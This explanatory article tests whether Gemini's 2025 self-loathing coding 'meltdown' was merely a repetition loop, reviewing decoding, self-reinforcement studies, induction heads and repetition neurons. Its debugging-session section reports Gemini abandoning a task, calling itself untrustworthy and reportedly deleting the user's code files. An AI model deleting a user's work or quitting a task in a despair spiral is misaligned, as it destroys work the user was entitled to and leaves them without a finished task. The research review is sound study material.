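# Repetition Loops and Text Degeneration as an Explanation of Language-Model Meltdowns

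## The Gemini transcript and the claim that it was only a loop

A language model that has been producing ordinary prose or code sometimes starts repeating the same phrase and continues until it hits a length limit or somebody stops it. Researchers call this a repetition loop, and they use the broader term text degeneration for any generated text that becomes repetitive or incoherent. In the summer of 2025, users of Google's Gemini models began posting examples in which the repeated text was self-reproach. The model had failed at a programming task and was writing that it was a fool, a failure and a disgrace. A *meltdown spiral* is a stretch of output like this, in which self-reproach or despair recurs and displaces the task.

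One explanation, the *pure-degeneration account*, is that meltdown spirals are ordinary repetition loops and that their emotional wording is incidental. A loop has to repeat some phrase, and in these cases it happened to be a sad one. If this account is right, a small change to how the software picks words should end the episodes. Otherwise, the change might remove the most visible symptom and leave the cause in place.

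### The debugging session

The best-known case comes from a Reddit user, Level-Impossible13, who in July 2025 posted the log of an attempt to build a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run) with Gemini. The user ran Gemini in Cursor, a code editor in which a model can edit files, run tests and read the results on its own, and left it unattended. Cursor served as the *harness*, the program that runs a model's tool calls, manages its context and determines when it stops.

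PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* follows the log in order. The early text reads like a tired but competent engineer's, mentioning a long session, a large refactoring, one more test run and cautious optimism. Two attempts later, Gemini called itself "an absolute fool" for missing a macro error. After four more attempts, it wrote "the moment of truth", immediately followed by "I am defeated", and then resumed work. Over more than 20 further attempts, its comments grew steadily bleaker. It wrote that it was at its wit's end, that it was "a monument to hubris", and that it was a broken man with no ideas left.

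Even well into the meltdown, the text was still partly about the compiler. Windows Central's *Google's Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding* reproduces a passage that begins with the prediction of a stroke, followed immediately by an explanation of the bug, which is that the operands are backwards. After that comes a promise to fix that one thing, very carefully, and to be "free from this torment" once the test passes.

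The test did not pass. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* quotes Gemini's last report, in which it predicted that it would have "a complete and total mental breakdown", be institutionalised, and write code on the walls of a padded room in its own feces. Business Insider's *Google says it's working on a fix for Gemini's self-loathing* (2025) quotes a calmer passage, in which Gemini proposed to take a break and return with fresh eyes, and apologised for the trouble, just before writing "I have failed you. I am a failure."

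Deccan Herald's *'I am a disgrace...'* prints in full the list that came next. Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet and the universe, then to all universes, the possible ones, the impossible ones as well, and whatever is not a universe. It went on to everything that exists or does not, at any time, and finished with "everything" and "nothing". The fourteen sentences open with the same words, and nearly every one names a larger object than the one before. After "nothing", Gemini dropped the object and repeated only "I am a disgrace", which PC Gamer counted 86 times. This change from a widening list to identical lines is used later to test the loop explanation.

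A user posted the log publicly and expected people to doubt it. These press reports don't include the version of Gemini or its settings, so nobody can rerun the session from them. But Google's staff treated the example as genuine, and other users reported similar cases. Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) describes a second Reddit user, TatoPennato, who had asked Gemini to merge some old files. Gemini called itself "useless" and an "idiot" as well as a disgrace. The article also attributes a June case to the engineer Duncan Haldane, whose screenshots show Gemini quitting, calling itself a fool and saying it could no longer be trusted. According to Engadget, it then deleted the code files it had made. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini Reportedly Exhibits Repetitive Self-Deprecating Responses Attributed to Bug* groups such reports,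 from June to early August 2025, as a single incident.

### Google's explanation

On 7 August 2025 Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied to an account on X that had reposted the June and July examples. "This is an annoying infinite looping bug we are working to fix!" he wrote, adding that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". A Google DeepMind spokesperson later gave the technology site Ars Technica a statement, which Windows Central reprinted. The spokesperson said that the bug "affects less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic", and that Google had already shipped updates addressing it in the month since the Reddit post and was still working on a fix.

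That is nearly all the company offered. Business Insider asked for comment and got no reply, and PC Gamer noted that Kilpatrick had not followed up. (Android Authority's reporter put the question to Gemini itself, and the answer attributed the posts to an infinite looping bug. Since the same answer acknowledged the news coverage, this adds nothing to what Kilpatrick had written.)

Google never explained what was looping. "Loop" could describe the 86 identical lines or, equally well, the dozens of failed repairs before them. The repairs seem closer to what the Reddit user meant by saying that Gemini "got trapped in loop". "Bug" might even refer to the software that serves the model rather than to the model. The label is harder still to interpret because Kilpatrick's diagnosis covered a post that included Haldane's June example. The lines that Business Insider and Android Authority quote from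 that example express despair but contain no repeated sentence.

The 1 percent figure is also ambiguous. It is an upper bound, but Google did not say whether it covers all runaway repetition or only the self-reproachful kind. Google has also not said which kind was more common, though it is in a position to know. People are more likely to share a screenshot of self-reproach than a page of repeated brackets. If most of the affected traffic was plain repetition, the famous transcripts could therefore be a biased sample of a fault that has no particular connection with despair. But if most of it was self-reproach, the pure-degeneration account would need to explain the wording.

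### How a model produces text

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into *next-token probabilities*, an estimate of how likely each token is to come next. The software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This process is called *autoregressive decoding*. The probabilities at each step depend on all the text so far, including the model's own output, and the process has no separate step for removing a sentence the model has already written.

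A model's *context window* is the text it can take into account at once. In a session like the one in Cursor, the window holds the user's request, the code, the error messages and the model's earlier comments, unless the harness trims or summarises them. So by the time Gemini predicted a breakdown, much of the text in its window may have been a record of its own failures.

*Attention* is the part of the network that uses earlier text to help predict the next token. At each position, it assigns a weight to every position up to that point, with the weights adding up to one, and mixes in information from those positions in proportion to their weights. A model has many units called attention heads that do this in parallel, and different heads can pick up different relations. For example, one might track the subject of a sentence while another finds an earlier copy of the current word.

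That leaves the choice of token. In *greedy decoding* the software always takes the most probable one. The alternative is to draw at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a number called the *temperature*. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that after "I am a" only three tokens were possible, "disgrace", "failure" and "fool", with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, "disgrace" has a probability of 67 percent. Lowering T to 0.5 stretches the gaps between the scores and raises it to 87 percent, while T = 2 shrinks the gaps and brings it down to 51 percent. As T approaches zero the top token takes all the probability, which is why sampling at temperature zero means greedy decoding.

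*Entropy* measures how spread out such a distribution is, and its formula in bits is H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i. It is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The maximum for three tokens is about 1.58 bits. In the example, entropy is 0.64 bits at T = 0.5, 1.20 at T = 1 and 1.47 at T = 2. A model deep inside a loop has very low entropy because it puts almost all its probability on the next token of the phrase it is repeating.

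The scores come from training. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, including many complaints by programmers about their bugs and themselves. *Post-training* then turns the model into an assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before the adjustment.

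Google's own researchers later studied these stages, though they were not looking for loops. In 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team took versions of two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, that had only been pretrained, and gave them SFT but no further training. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that the resulting models scored much like the finished products on a range of safety tests. A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, included a test for what the team called negative emotion, in which the model was repeatedly told it was wrong and an automated rater scored the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. The score fell when the team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts borrowed from another model family, Olmo, and it made little difference which model had written the answers. The team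 took this to suggest that the trait depends on something about Gemini's own fine-tuning prompts, though they also saw signs of a difference already present after pretraining.

They did not pursue it further, and the post does not discuss the 2025 transcript. It is still a different kind of explanation from Kilpatrick's, though the two could both be true. He described a malfunction, whereas the researchers were studying a disposition that appears when somebody keeps telling the model it has failed.

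### The account in four premises

Kilpatrick wrote a two-sentence post, not an argument. To get from "infinite looping bug" to the conclusion that the despair was an accident takes four premises:

1. Loops begin for reasons unrelated to emotion.
2. Once a loop has begun, self-reinforcement keeps it going.
3. The emotional wording plays no causal part.
4. Suppressing repetition would therefore stop meltdowns.

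The first is about onset. A loop should start just as readily whatever the tone or subject of the surrounding text, whether the cause is a low temperature, a very long context or a problem with no good next step. In the Cursor session, the length of the log and the difficulty of fixing the bug would matter, and Gemini's remarks about itself would not.

*Self-reinforcement*, in the second premise, is the rise in a passage's probability each time it is repeated in the context. If the chance of another "I am a disgrace" after each one were a steady 90 percent, which is already very high for a whole sentence, fewer than one in 7,000 first occurrences would lead to 85 more. At 99 percent, 43 percent would. A run of 86 therefore requires each repetition to be close to certain, and the sentence would not be that likely at the outset in any sensible writer's text. Something must raise its probability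 during the run, and according to the second premise, the repetition does.

Under the third premise, the wording can have a source but has no effects. A defender of the account can fully accept one popular explanation, which Engadget picked up from a commenter, that Gemini had learned from people who write this way when their code won't work. But if the premise is right, and every "disgrace" were replaced with a neutral word of similar frequency while everything else stayed the same, the loop should start at the same point and last as long. The log's steadily darker tone over those 20-odd attempts would then have contributed only vocabulary to the ending.

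The fourth premise is the practical one, and it depends on the others. If repetition is all that sustains a meltdown, then a *repetition penalty*, a decoding rule that lowers the scores of tokens already present in the text, should stop it. In the Cursor session, suppressing repeats from the start should then have left the user with a long list of failed repairs, and perhaps a compiler that was still broken, but no breakdown at the end.

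## How repeated text makes itself more probable

A lot of evidence supports self-reinforcement, the second premise of the pure-degeneration account. Researchers described the effect years before coding agents were left to run unattended, and have since measured it in more than twenty models. Their results also let us estimate how strong the effect would have to be to produce 86 copies of one sentence.

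### Early evidence from GPT-2

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) popularized the term "text degeneration" in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens each. With greedy decoding, 74 percent of the continuations ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row, compared with 0.28 percent of texts written by people.

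Greedy decoding looks only one token ahead, but loops also appeared 29 percent of the time with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and prefers the one with the highest overall probability. Beam search was working as intended, because GPT-2 gave its highest probabilities to text that no person would write, whereas human writing regularly uses words to which the model assigns lower probability.

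Drawing each token at random from the full probabilities almost eliminated loops, but the text often drifted into nonsense. As a compromise, Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, or *top-p* sampling. The software keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 0.95, and draws only from that set. With nucleus sampling, the repetition rate was 0.36 percent, close to the rate in human text.

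"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" plotted the probability of a phrase as it was repeated and found that it rose with each repetition, "creating a positive feedback loop". This happened with the vast majority of the phrases tested, including random ones. The paper did not take the measurement much further.

### Repeating a sentence a hundred times

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words. They then repeated a sentence up to 100 times in a row in the model's context and recorded the probability that the model gave to each token of each copy.

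Their example is "I love oranges." The first time the sentence appears, "oranges" is one of many words that could follow "I love". The second time, the context already contains "I love" followed by "oranges", and the model can copy it. They pasted the repeated sentences in by hand because a model does not reliably loop when prompted, and because real loops often contain small variations that make the copies hard to compare. Pasting them in also let them test sentences that the model would never have produced.

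Call the original sentence copy 0 and the later ones copies 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let L be the number of tokens in the sentence, and P(n, l) the probability of the l-th token in copy n, given everything before it. Xu and colleagues defined three measures:

- *Average token probability*, TP_n = (1/L) Σ_l P(n, l), is the mean probability of the tokens in copy n.
- *Rate of increased token probability*, IP_n, is the fraction of tokens for which P(n, l) is greater than P(0, l), meaning that the token has become more probable than it was the first time.
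- *Winner rate*, WR_n, is the fraction of tokens that have become more probable and are also the model's top choice at that point.

The winner rate has the most direct connection with loops. If it reaches 1, greedy decoding will reproduce the whole sentence.

Xu and colleagues averaged these measures over 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from a corpus of books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. A single earlier copy made more than 90 percent of the tokens more probable. All three measures rose as the copies accumulated, then levelled off. The random strings showed the effect too, but more weakly. When they split the Wikipedia sentences into five equal groups by initial probability, the sentences that started with the highest probabilities also ended with the highest.

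A model's own output is unusually prone to looping. Greedy or near-greedy decoding produces sentences to which the model already assigned high probability, and repetition raises the probability of such sentences most.

Xu and colleagues found that more probable sentences are easier to repeat, which also complicates the claim that wording is incidental. By the time Gemini first wrote "I am a disgrace" as a complete sentence, fourteen sentences in its context already began with those words. The sentence was therefore probably quite likely, which would have made it easier to repeat. So the choice of words can affect a loop even if their emotional meaning has no effect. Replacing "disgrace" with a neutral word would test the third premise fairly only if the new word were as probable in that context, not just as common in English.

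The paper's remedy is a training method called DITTO. It uses artificial texts, each made of one repeated sentence, to train the model to give each token about half the probability it had in the previous copy. Under greedy decoding, this reduced the share of duplicate sentences from 14.5 to 2.9 percent. In the pasted-sentence test, the probabilities now fell as the sentence was repeated.

### Larger models and the source of the habit

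A model of that size is tiny by current standards, but much larger ones show the same problem. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested two families of models, OPT and LLaMA, from 125 million to 65 billion parameters. Every model showed a strong effect after ten copies. When they repeated the sentence "Answer is A" to the smallest LLaMA, the probability of "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1.

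They also corrected the earlier result on random strings. In their experiments, the probability of these strings started near zero and still rose to near one with repetition. They attribute the difference from the earlier result to larger models and far more training text. This supports the pure-degeneration account, because it means a large model can get stuck on a sentence that makes no sense and expresses no despair.

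Yan and colleagues then weakened the repetition by replacing most of the tokens in each copy with random ones and keeping only two fixed. When the two were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, and the distance made little difference. Exact repetition is therefore the extreme case of a more general effect. In Gemini's widening list of disgraces, an effect of this kind would have made another sentence with the same opening more likely, but would not have determined which object came next.

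Models learn this from human text even though human text rarely repeats a sentence back to back. In Wikitext-103, only 0.02 percent of sentences are the same as the one before. To explain this, Yan and colleagues counted words across 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They found that the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again. For example, an article about whales will keep mentioning whales. A model that learns this pattern predicts ordinary text better, and they infer that it then extends the pattern to whole phrases.

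*Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) also attributes degeneration to the training data. It reports that repetition in the training text correlates strongly with degeneration in the output, and that making the model ignore some of the repeated words during training greatly reduces the degeneration. It argues that DITTO and several rival methods all work because they penalise repetition in the training data.

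If this is right, self-reinforcement is a side effect of copying, which a model needs in order to reuse a name or a variable that appeared earlier. Researchers usually attribute this copying to attention heads called induction heads. When the earlier text is itself a repetition, copying can dominate the model's predictions.

### Entering a loop and staying in it

*FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, August 2026) studies pruned models, from which engineers have removed some internal parts so that they need less computing power to run. A Llama model continued Wikipedia passages before and after pruning. With top-p sampling, pruning raised the share of outputs dominated by a repeated phrase from 5.9 percent to between 12 and 15 percent, depending on which parts were removed. With greedy decoding, the share rose from 27 to about 63 percent. Other measures of a model's quality can look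 almost unchanged after pruning, so someone who checked only those might miss the damage.

They also repeated the pasted-sentence test with ten copies. In a pruned model that had undergone ordinary retraining, the probability of continuing the loop rose quickly and then flattened out at a high level, as Xu and colleagues had found four years earlier. The effect therefore persists in a newer generation of models, even after a quarter of a network's width is removed.

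The more useful addition is that Lee and colleagues separate the risk of entering a loop from the risk of staying in it. They give an upper bound on the chance that repetition takes over an output:

P(degenerate output) ≤ R × ρ^ℓ

Here R is the chance of entering a loop, ρ is the highest chance of remaining in it for one more step, and ℓ is the number of steps it must last to dominate the text. Halving R halves the bound, but a small change in ρ can have a far larger effect because ρ is raised to a power. With ℓ = 100, lowering ρ from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces the factor it contributes from 0.37 to 0.006.

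Many loops apparently depend on one or two token choices that could easily have been different. Lee and colleagues generated 1,000 texts with the unpruned model and located the point where each loop began. They changed only the first two tokens there, choosing from the model's own top two candidates, and let the model continue. The rate of degenerate outputs dropped from 5.9 to 0.7 percent with sampling, and from 27 to 11 percent with greedy decoding.

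Two training methods, FOCUS and RePAIR, reduce repetition in pruned models. FOCUS retrains the pruned model to imitate the original, giving extra weight to tokens the original was confident about. RePAIR takes pairs of continuations from the point where a loop began, one repetitive and one normal, and trains the model to prefer the normal one. In a pruned 8-billion-parameter Llama, the two methods together cut the share of repetitive outputs from 7.3 to 0.6 percent.

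### How long a loop lasts

A calculation in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) can be used to estimate how strong the effect would have to be to produce the end of the Gemini transcript. The text of a continuing loop is known in advance, so the probability that the loop survives is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the probability of completing one more copy is a constant Q, the expected number of further copies is Q/(1 − Q).

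Suppose that "I am a disgrace." is five tokens long and that each token has a 0.99 probability of continuing the loop. The probability Q of repeating the whole sentence is then 0.99^5, or about 0.951, and the loop lasts for about 19 further copies on average, or 20 rounds counting the first. An average of 86 rounds requires a Q of about 0.988, or roughly 0.9977 per token. These figures are only for illustration, since Google has not published Gemini's probabilities and the sentence may not be five tokens long in Gemini's vocabulary.

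Loop lengths also vary widely around their average. If each token had a 0.99 probability of continuing the loop, 1.4 percent of loops would still reach 86 rounds by chance, and people share the extreme cases. At 0.9977 per token, only about 37 percent would get that far.

The constant probability is the least realistic part of the example, because self-reinforcement makes the probability grow. In a more realistic version, the tokens might have a probability of 0.7 each in the second copy, 0.9 in the third, 0.97 in the fourth, 0.99 in the fifth and 0.998 from then on (these numbers are also invented). Only 8 percent of first sentences would lead to four repeats, but the loops that got that far would run for another 99 copies on average. This is how a model can write a sentence thousands of times without looping and then occasionally fill a page with it.

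Real models reach probabilities this high. Chen and Wang extended the pasted-sentence test to 200 copies on eleven newer models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. By the end, the typical token had a probability of about 0.9975 in Llama 3.2 3B, which showed the weakest effect, and was practically certain in Google's Gemma 2 9B, which showed the strongest. However, a loop continues only if the model repeats every token, so a single less probable token can break it even when the typical token is almost certain.

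Top-p sampling can remove any chance of escaping a loop. With a threshold of 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.99 fills the permitted set by itself, so the 1 percent chance of drawing a different token becomes zero. Chen and Wang call a loop locked once this holds for every token in the sentence. At this threshold, between 71 and 100 percent of the passages they tested, depending on the model, were locked through the last ten measured repetitions, while none were locked without a cut-off. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced partly to reduce repetition, therefore makes a loop less likely to start but can make an established one impossible to leave. If the Cursor session used a similar setting, the number 86 might only reflect when something outside the model stopped the output.

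### The first sentence

Chen and Wang describe their subject as "the exit rather than the entrance", which also describes most of this evidence. Self-reinforcement explains why a loop persists, but not why the model first wrote the sentence it repeats.

Repetition may have some influence shortly before a loop starts. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) studied models that listen and talk at the same time and often end up repeating themselves after several minutes. In one model, PersonaPlex, the word that came to dominate a loop was already becoming more frequent before the loop began. They also inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not occurred. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds. If text models behave similarly, a loop tends to form from words the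 model has already been using. That would not explain why Gemini had already been using words like "failure" and "disgrace".

There is also evidence that the influence of repeated text weakens once the text moves on. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) put up to 30 copies of a noun in the context and measured the noun's probability in two places. Directly after the copies, the probability rose and levelled off at around 20 copies in the three models tested there. At the end of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", it typically rose at first and then fell as more copies were added. In all 13 models tested, the average word had lost between 14 and 73 percent of its peak probability by 30 copies. These were single nouns in short artificial prompts, so the result may not carry over to whole sentences in a coding session. Still, it's a reason to doubt that heavy repetition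 in one passage will automatically bring the same words back in the next.

In the earlier part of the Gemini transcript, the bleak comments differed in wording and had code, test results and bug reports between them. Gemini wrote its first "I am a disgrace" at the end of that sequence, before there was any loop of identical sentences to sustain it. In the pasted-sentence experiments, the researchers supplied the first copy, so the results don't show what made Gemini write the sentence the first time.

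## Induction heads and other copying machinery

Self-reinforcement describes how a model's outputs change as a sentence is repeated in its context. Inside the network, the best-known source of this effect is the *induction head*, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. Researchers understand this circuit well in small models, but it is less clear how many loops it accounts for, and whether it starts them or contributes only after they have begun.

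### Completing "I am a"

Suppose the context contains "I am a disgrace." and the model has just written "I am a" again. Finding the earlier "a" isn't enough, because the token to copy is the one after it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers get around this:

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* copies information about each token into the position that follows. The position of "disgrace" now carries a record that the token before it was "a".
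2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the newest "a" with these records. It finds a match at "disgrace" and puts much of its attention weight there.
3. The head's output raises the score of the token it has attended to, so "disgrace" becomes more likely to come next.

The general rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B], for any A and B. Once the model has written "disgrace", the same steps make the full stop more likely, then "I", and so on through the sentence.

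An induction head that matched only "a" would have far too many matches in a log like Gemini's, including "a monument to hubris". But some induction heads match several preceding tokens, and "I am a" has far fewer matches.

To find these heads, researchers feed a model a sequence of tokens twice. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 common tokens and gives each head the score

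I = (1/(N − 1)) Σ a(i, i − N + 1)

Here N is the length of the sequence, a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j, and the sum runs over every token in the second copy except the last. A head scores 1 if it always attends only to the token that followed the current token in the first copy.

### Why models have induction heads

Copying is useful because a model can better predict text late in a document if it can use what came earlier. This improvement, which needs no change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. In nearly all of their 34 models, it rose abruptly early in training, in the same narrow window when induction heads appeared. The exceptions were ordinary single-layer models, which cannot feed one head's output into another. When the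 researchers changed the design so that one layer could combine a token with its predecessor, single-layer models improved too.

Induction heads can also make some predictions worse, which Olsson and colleagues illustrate with the opening of *Harry Potter*. After the heads had formed, a model was better at predicting later mentions of "the Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

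Some induction heads can also match items that are similar rather than identical. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on the categories of the two words. The head directed about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines of the right category. A head like this could in principle help extend a list such as Gemini's, which kept its form while its objects grew, but nobody has tested this.

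In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning, but for large models Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlations. Newer work suggests that copying is spread widely through a network. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that disabling the five strongest induction heads in each of several models destroyed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the benefit the model got from seeing a random sequence a second time. In Pythia-2.8B, a research model from the non-profit EleutherAI, destroying 97 percent of that benefit required removing 443 of the 1,024 heads.

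Current models still copy a lot. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of seven models' written reasoning repeated short sequences from the prompt. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the overlap ranged from 20 percent for Claude to 44 percent for a small Qwen model, and it grew in every model as the prompts got longer. These figures don't show which heads did the copying, and much of it may have been useful.

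### Evidence that copying circuits drive loops

The boldest argument that induction heads cause repetition is in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), who have since withdrawn the paper. They asked models with up to 9 billion parameters to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. The models mostly repeated it more times than requested, and far more when the requested number passed a certain point.

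To explain this, they estimated how much each head contributed to copying, and labelled the top 2 percent induction heads. Their "toxicity ratio" is these heads' share of the total influence of all heads:

τ = Σ_induction |I_h| / Σ_all |I_h|

where I_h is the influence of head h. They called a model's state toxic when τ reached 0.65. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio rose sharply during runaway repetition and stayed fairly low on ordinary test questions. Entropy also fell much faster in the toxic state.

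Even without the withdrawal, this would be weak evidence about spontaneous loops. The prompts asked for repetition, so we would expect the copying heads to be active. The proof that toxicity makes entropy collapse also depends on the assumption that one token already has nearly all the probability.

In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), a separate group, found a similar pattern without asking models to repeat a single token. They gave models long documents with instructions designed to cause loops, and used greedy decoding. The output stayed varied for a while, then its variety collapsed as some attention heads concentrated on a short stretch at the end of the context. Smaller models collapsed earlier and more often.

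*LoopGuard* also explains why such a state is stable. Many models represent position by the distance between tokens. Once a text repeats every P tokens, each new token has nearly the same neighbours at the same distances as the token P places earlier. The attention weights are therefore almost the same, and so is the prediction of the next token.

Attention heads are only part of the network. Between the attention layers are feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, and their individual units are called neurons. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons connected with loops in four models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each model and marked the point where the repeated passage began for the second time. For each neuron n, they calculated

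Δ_n = ā_n − a_n

where a_n is its average activation over the 30 tokens before that point and ā_n its average over the 30 tokens from that point on. The neurons with the largest differences are *repetition neurons*. The last layer held more of them than any other layer, and there was a second, smaller peak around the middle of the network.

A neuron that becomes active during repetition may not cause it, so Hiraoka and Inui switched such neurons off at the start of each loop. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25 percent, or 35 percent with the best settings. They estimate that these neurons account for roughly 30 percent of the problem and leave the rest unexplained. Boosting the neurons in normal text produced loops, but boosting randomly chosen neurons also produced many, so a general disturbance of the network may be enough to start a loop.

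The connection between repetition neurons and induction heads is uncertain. Hiraoka and Inui found both concentrated in some of the same layers of Google's Gemma-2B, but found no strong alignment in Pythia or Llama. In a follow-up, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) disabled them separately and together in Llama-3.1-8B and tested whether the model could still recognise patterns such as "XHXH" from ten examples. Disabling 250 late repetition neurons lowered recall (the share of patterned inputs the model identified) by about 40 to 68 percentage points, and disabling the top 3 percent of induction heads lowered it by 53 to 77. Disabling both lowered it by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks.

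Doan and colleagues infer a cascade in which induction heads detect a pattern and then activate neurons that enforce it, but their results also fit other arrangements. In a strict chain, fully disabling either the heads or the neurons would cause the whole loss, so the extra loss from disabling both suggests either that some of the neurons work without those heads or that other heads took over. Their test on looping text also gives the cascade only mixed support. Disabling induction heads reduced repetition, but disabling random heads also reduced it somewhat, and disabling more than the top 3 percent of induction heads brought some of the repetition back.

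*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes a single loop circuit look even less likely. The researchers asked Google's open Gemma 4 models for long factual lists. The smallest model, asked for the 88 constellations, got most of the first 47 right and then answered "Volans" for every remaining number. The researchers traced which neurons contributed most to loops like this. Even between looping answers to the same prompt, the 100 highest-ranked neurons overlapped by only about 10 percent in one model and 20 percent in another. The number of neurons edited to reduce looping also varied, from one in the smallest model to 1,062 in the largest. Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that they have not found a universal loop circuit.

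### Identical loops with different causes

*Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) is the most direct test of whether loops share one mechanism. Mahaut and Franzon made the same model produce the same loop in two ways and compared what happened inside the model each time.

They cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia continue them with greedy decoding. About 82 percent of the continuations fell into a loop. For these *natural* loops, the prompt was the original fragment plus the text the model wrote before the loop began. To *induce* the same loop, they replaced that prompt with two copies of the repeated passage, and the model kept repeating it every time. Each natural loop and its induced counterpart therefore had the same output but different preceding text.

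In natural loops, the model gave the repeated tokens high probability from the beginning. In induced loops, their probability started much lower and climbed steeply, while entropy dropped rapidly after the second cycle. After several cycles, the two conditions looked much alike. Some of the early gap probably comes from the experiment's design, since a passage is less predictable without the text that led up to it.

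The difference in attention heads between natural and induced loops is harder to dismiss. For each head, Mahaut and Franzon estimated how strongly its output favoured the next token of the loop over the most likely token that would break it. In natural loops, most heads favoured continuing at least slightly, and none strongly favoured breaking the loop. In induced loops, most heads had almost no effect, a few strongly favoured continuing, and others favoured breaking the loop more with each cycle. One head in the eighth layer favoured continuing in natural loops and breaking in induced ones. A head in the tenth layer contributed strongly only to induced loops.

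Two other heads, in the fourth and ninth layers, contributed in both conditions. In natural loops, their contribution was small at first and rose abruptly at the second cycle. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that many heads together start a natural loop, and that its first repetitions then give the copying heads something to copy. By that point, the context contains two identical passages, like those the researchers supplied in the induced condition.

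The two kinds of loop also reacted differently to top-p sampling. When the context contained several cycles, induced loops usually kept the same wording even at high thresholds, while natural loops changed their wording more. In one example, greedy decoding repeated an advertisement for a free download of *Mortal Kombat: Legacy*. At a threshold of 0.2, the natural prompt led to a loop about a different film, and at 0.6 the text stopped looping. The induced loop repeated the *Mortal Kombat* advertisement at every setting.

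These results come from fairly small models that had only been pretrained. The contrast between heads was weaker in a 70-million-parameter Pythia, which relied on the same two heads in both conditions. It reappeared in a 6.9-billion-parameter version, but Mahaut and Franzon had to run that model at reduced numerical precision, and they treat the result with caution. Nobody has repeated the comparison on a current assistant or a coding agent.

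If the finding carries over, the second premise of the pure-degeneration account can stand, because copying heads help sustain even a natural loop after about two cycles. But the 86 identical lines at the end of Gemini's log would then be weak evidence of how the loop began, because the widening list just before them had already given copying heads plenty to copy. The earlier, varied self-reproach gave them much less. If many heads responding to the wider context pushed the model towards that self-reproach, then the explanation has to include the context, which was a long record of failure. Mahaut and Franzon did not test whether a prompt's tone matters.

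### Training data or the trained network

Researchers also disagree about where the tendency to loop comes from. Li and colleagues attribute it to repetition in the training text. They sorted the passages in five collections of text by how repetitive they were, divided each collection into six parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Their measure, rep-2, is the share of two-word sequences in a text that repeat an earlier one. Besides the correlation already mentioned, they found that the models amplified the repetition in their training text more than tenfold.

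They then trained GPT-2 on the whole of Wikitext-103 while randomly hiding repeated phrases from its attention. This lowered the rep-2 score of its output from 47 to 10 percent, against 4 percent for human text. Hiding the same number of random words lowered it only to 38 percent, so most of the reduction came from hiding repeated words in particular. However, the model also became worse at predicting real text, which fits the idea that copying is useful for prediction.

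Later training also affects how much a model repeats itself. Llama 2 had a rep-2 score of 48 percent before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on instructions and answers with little repetition lowered it to 15 percent, while fine-tuning on a more repetitive dataset made from Wikipedia raised it to 54 percent.

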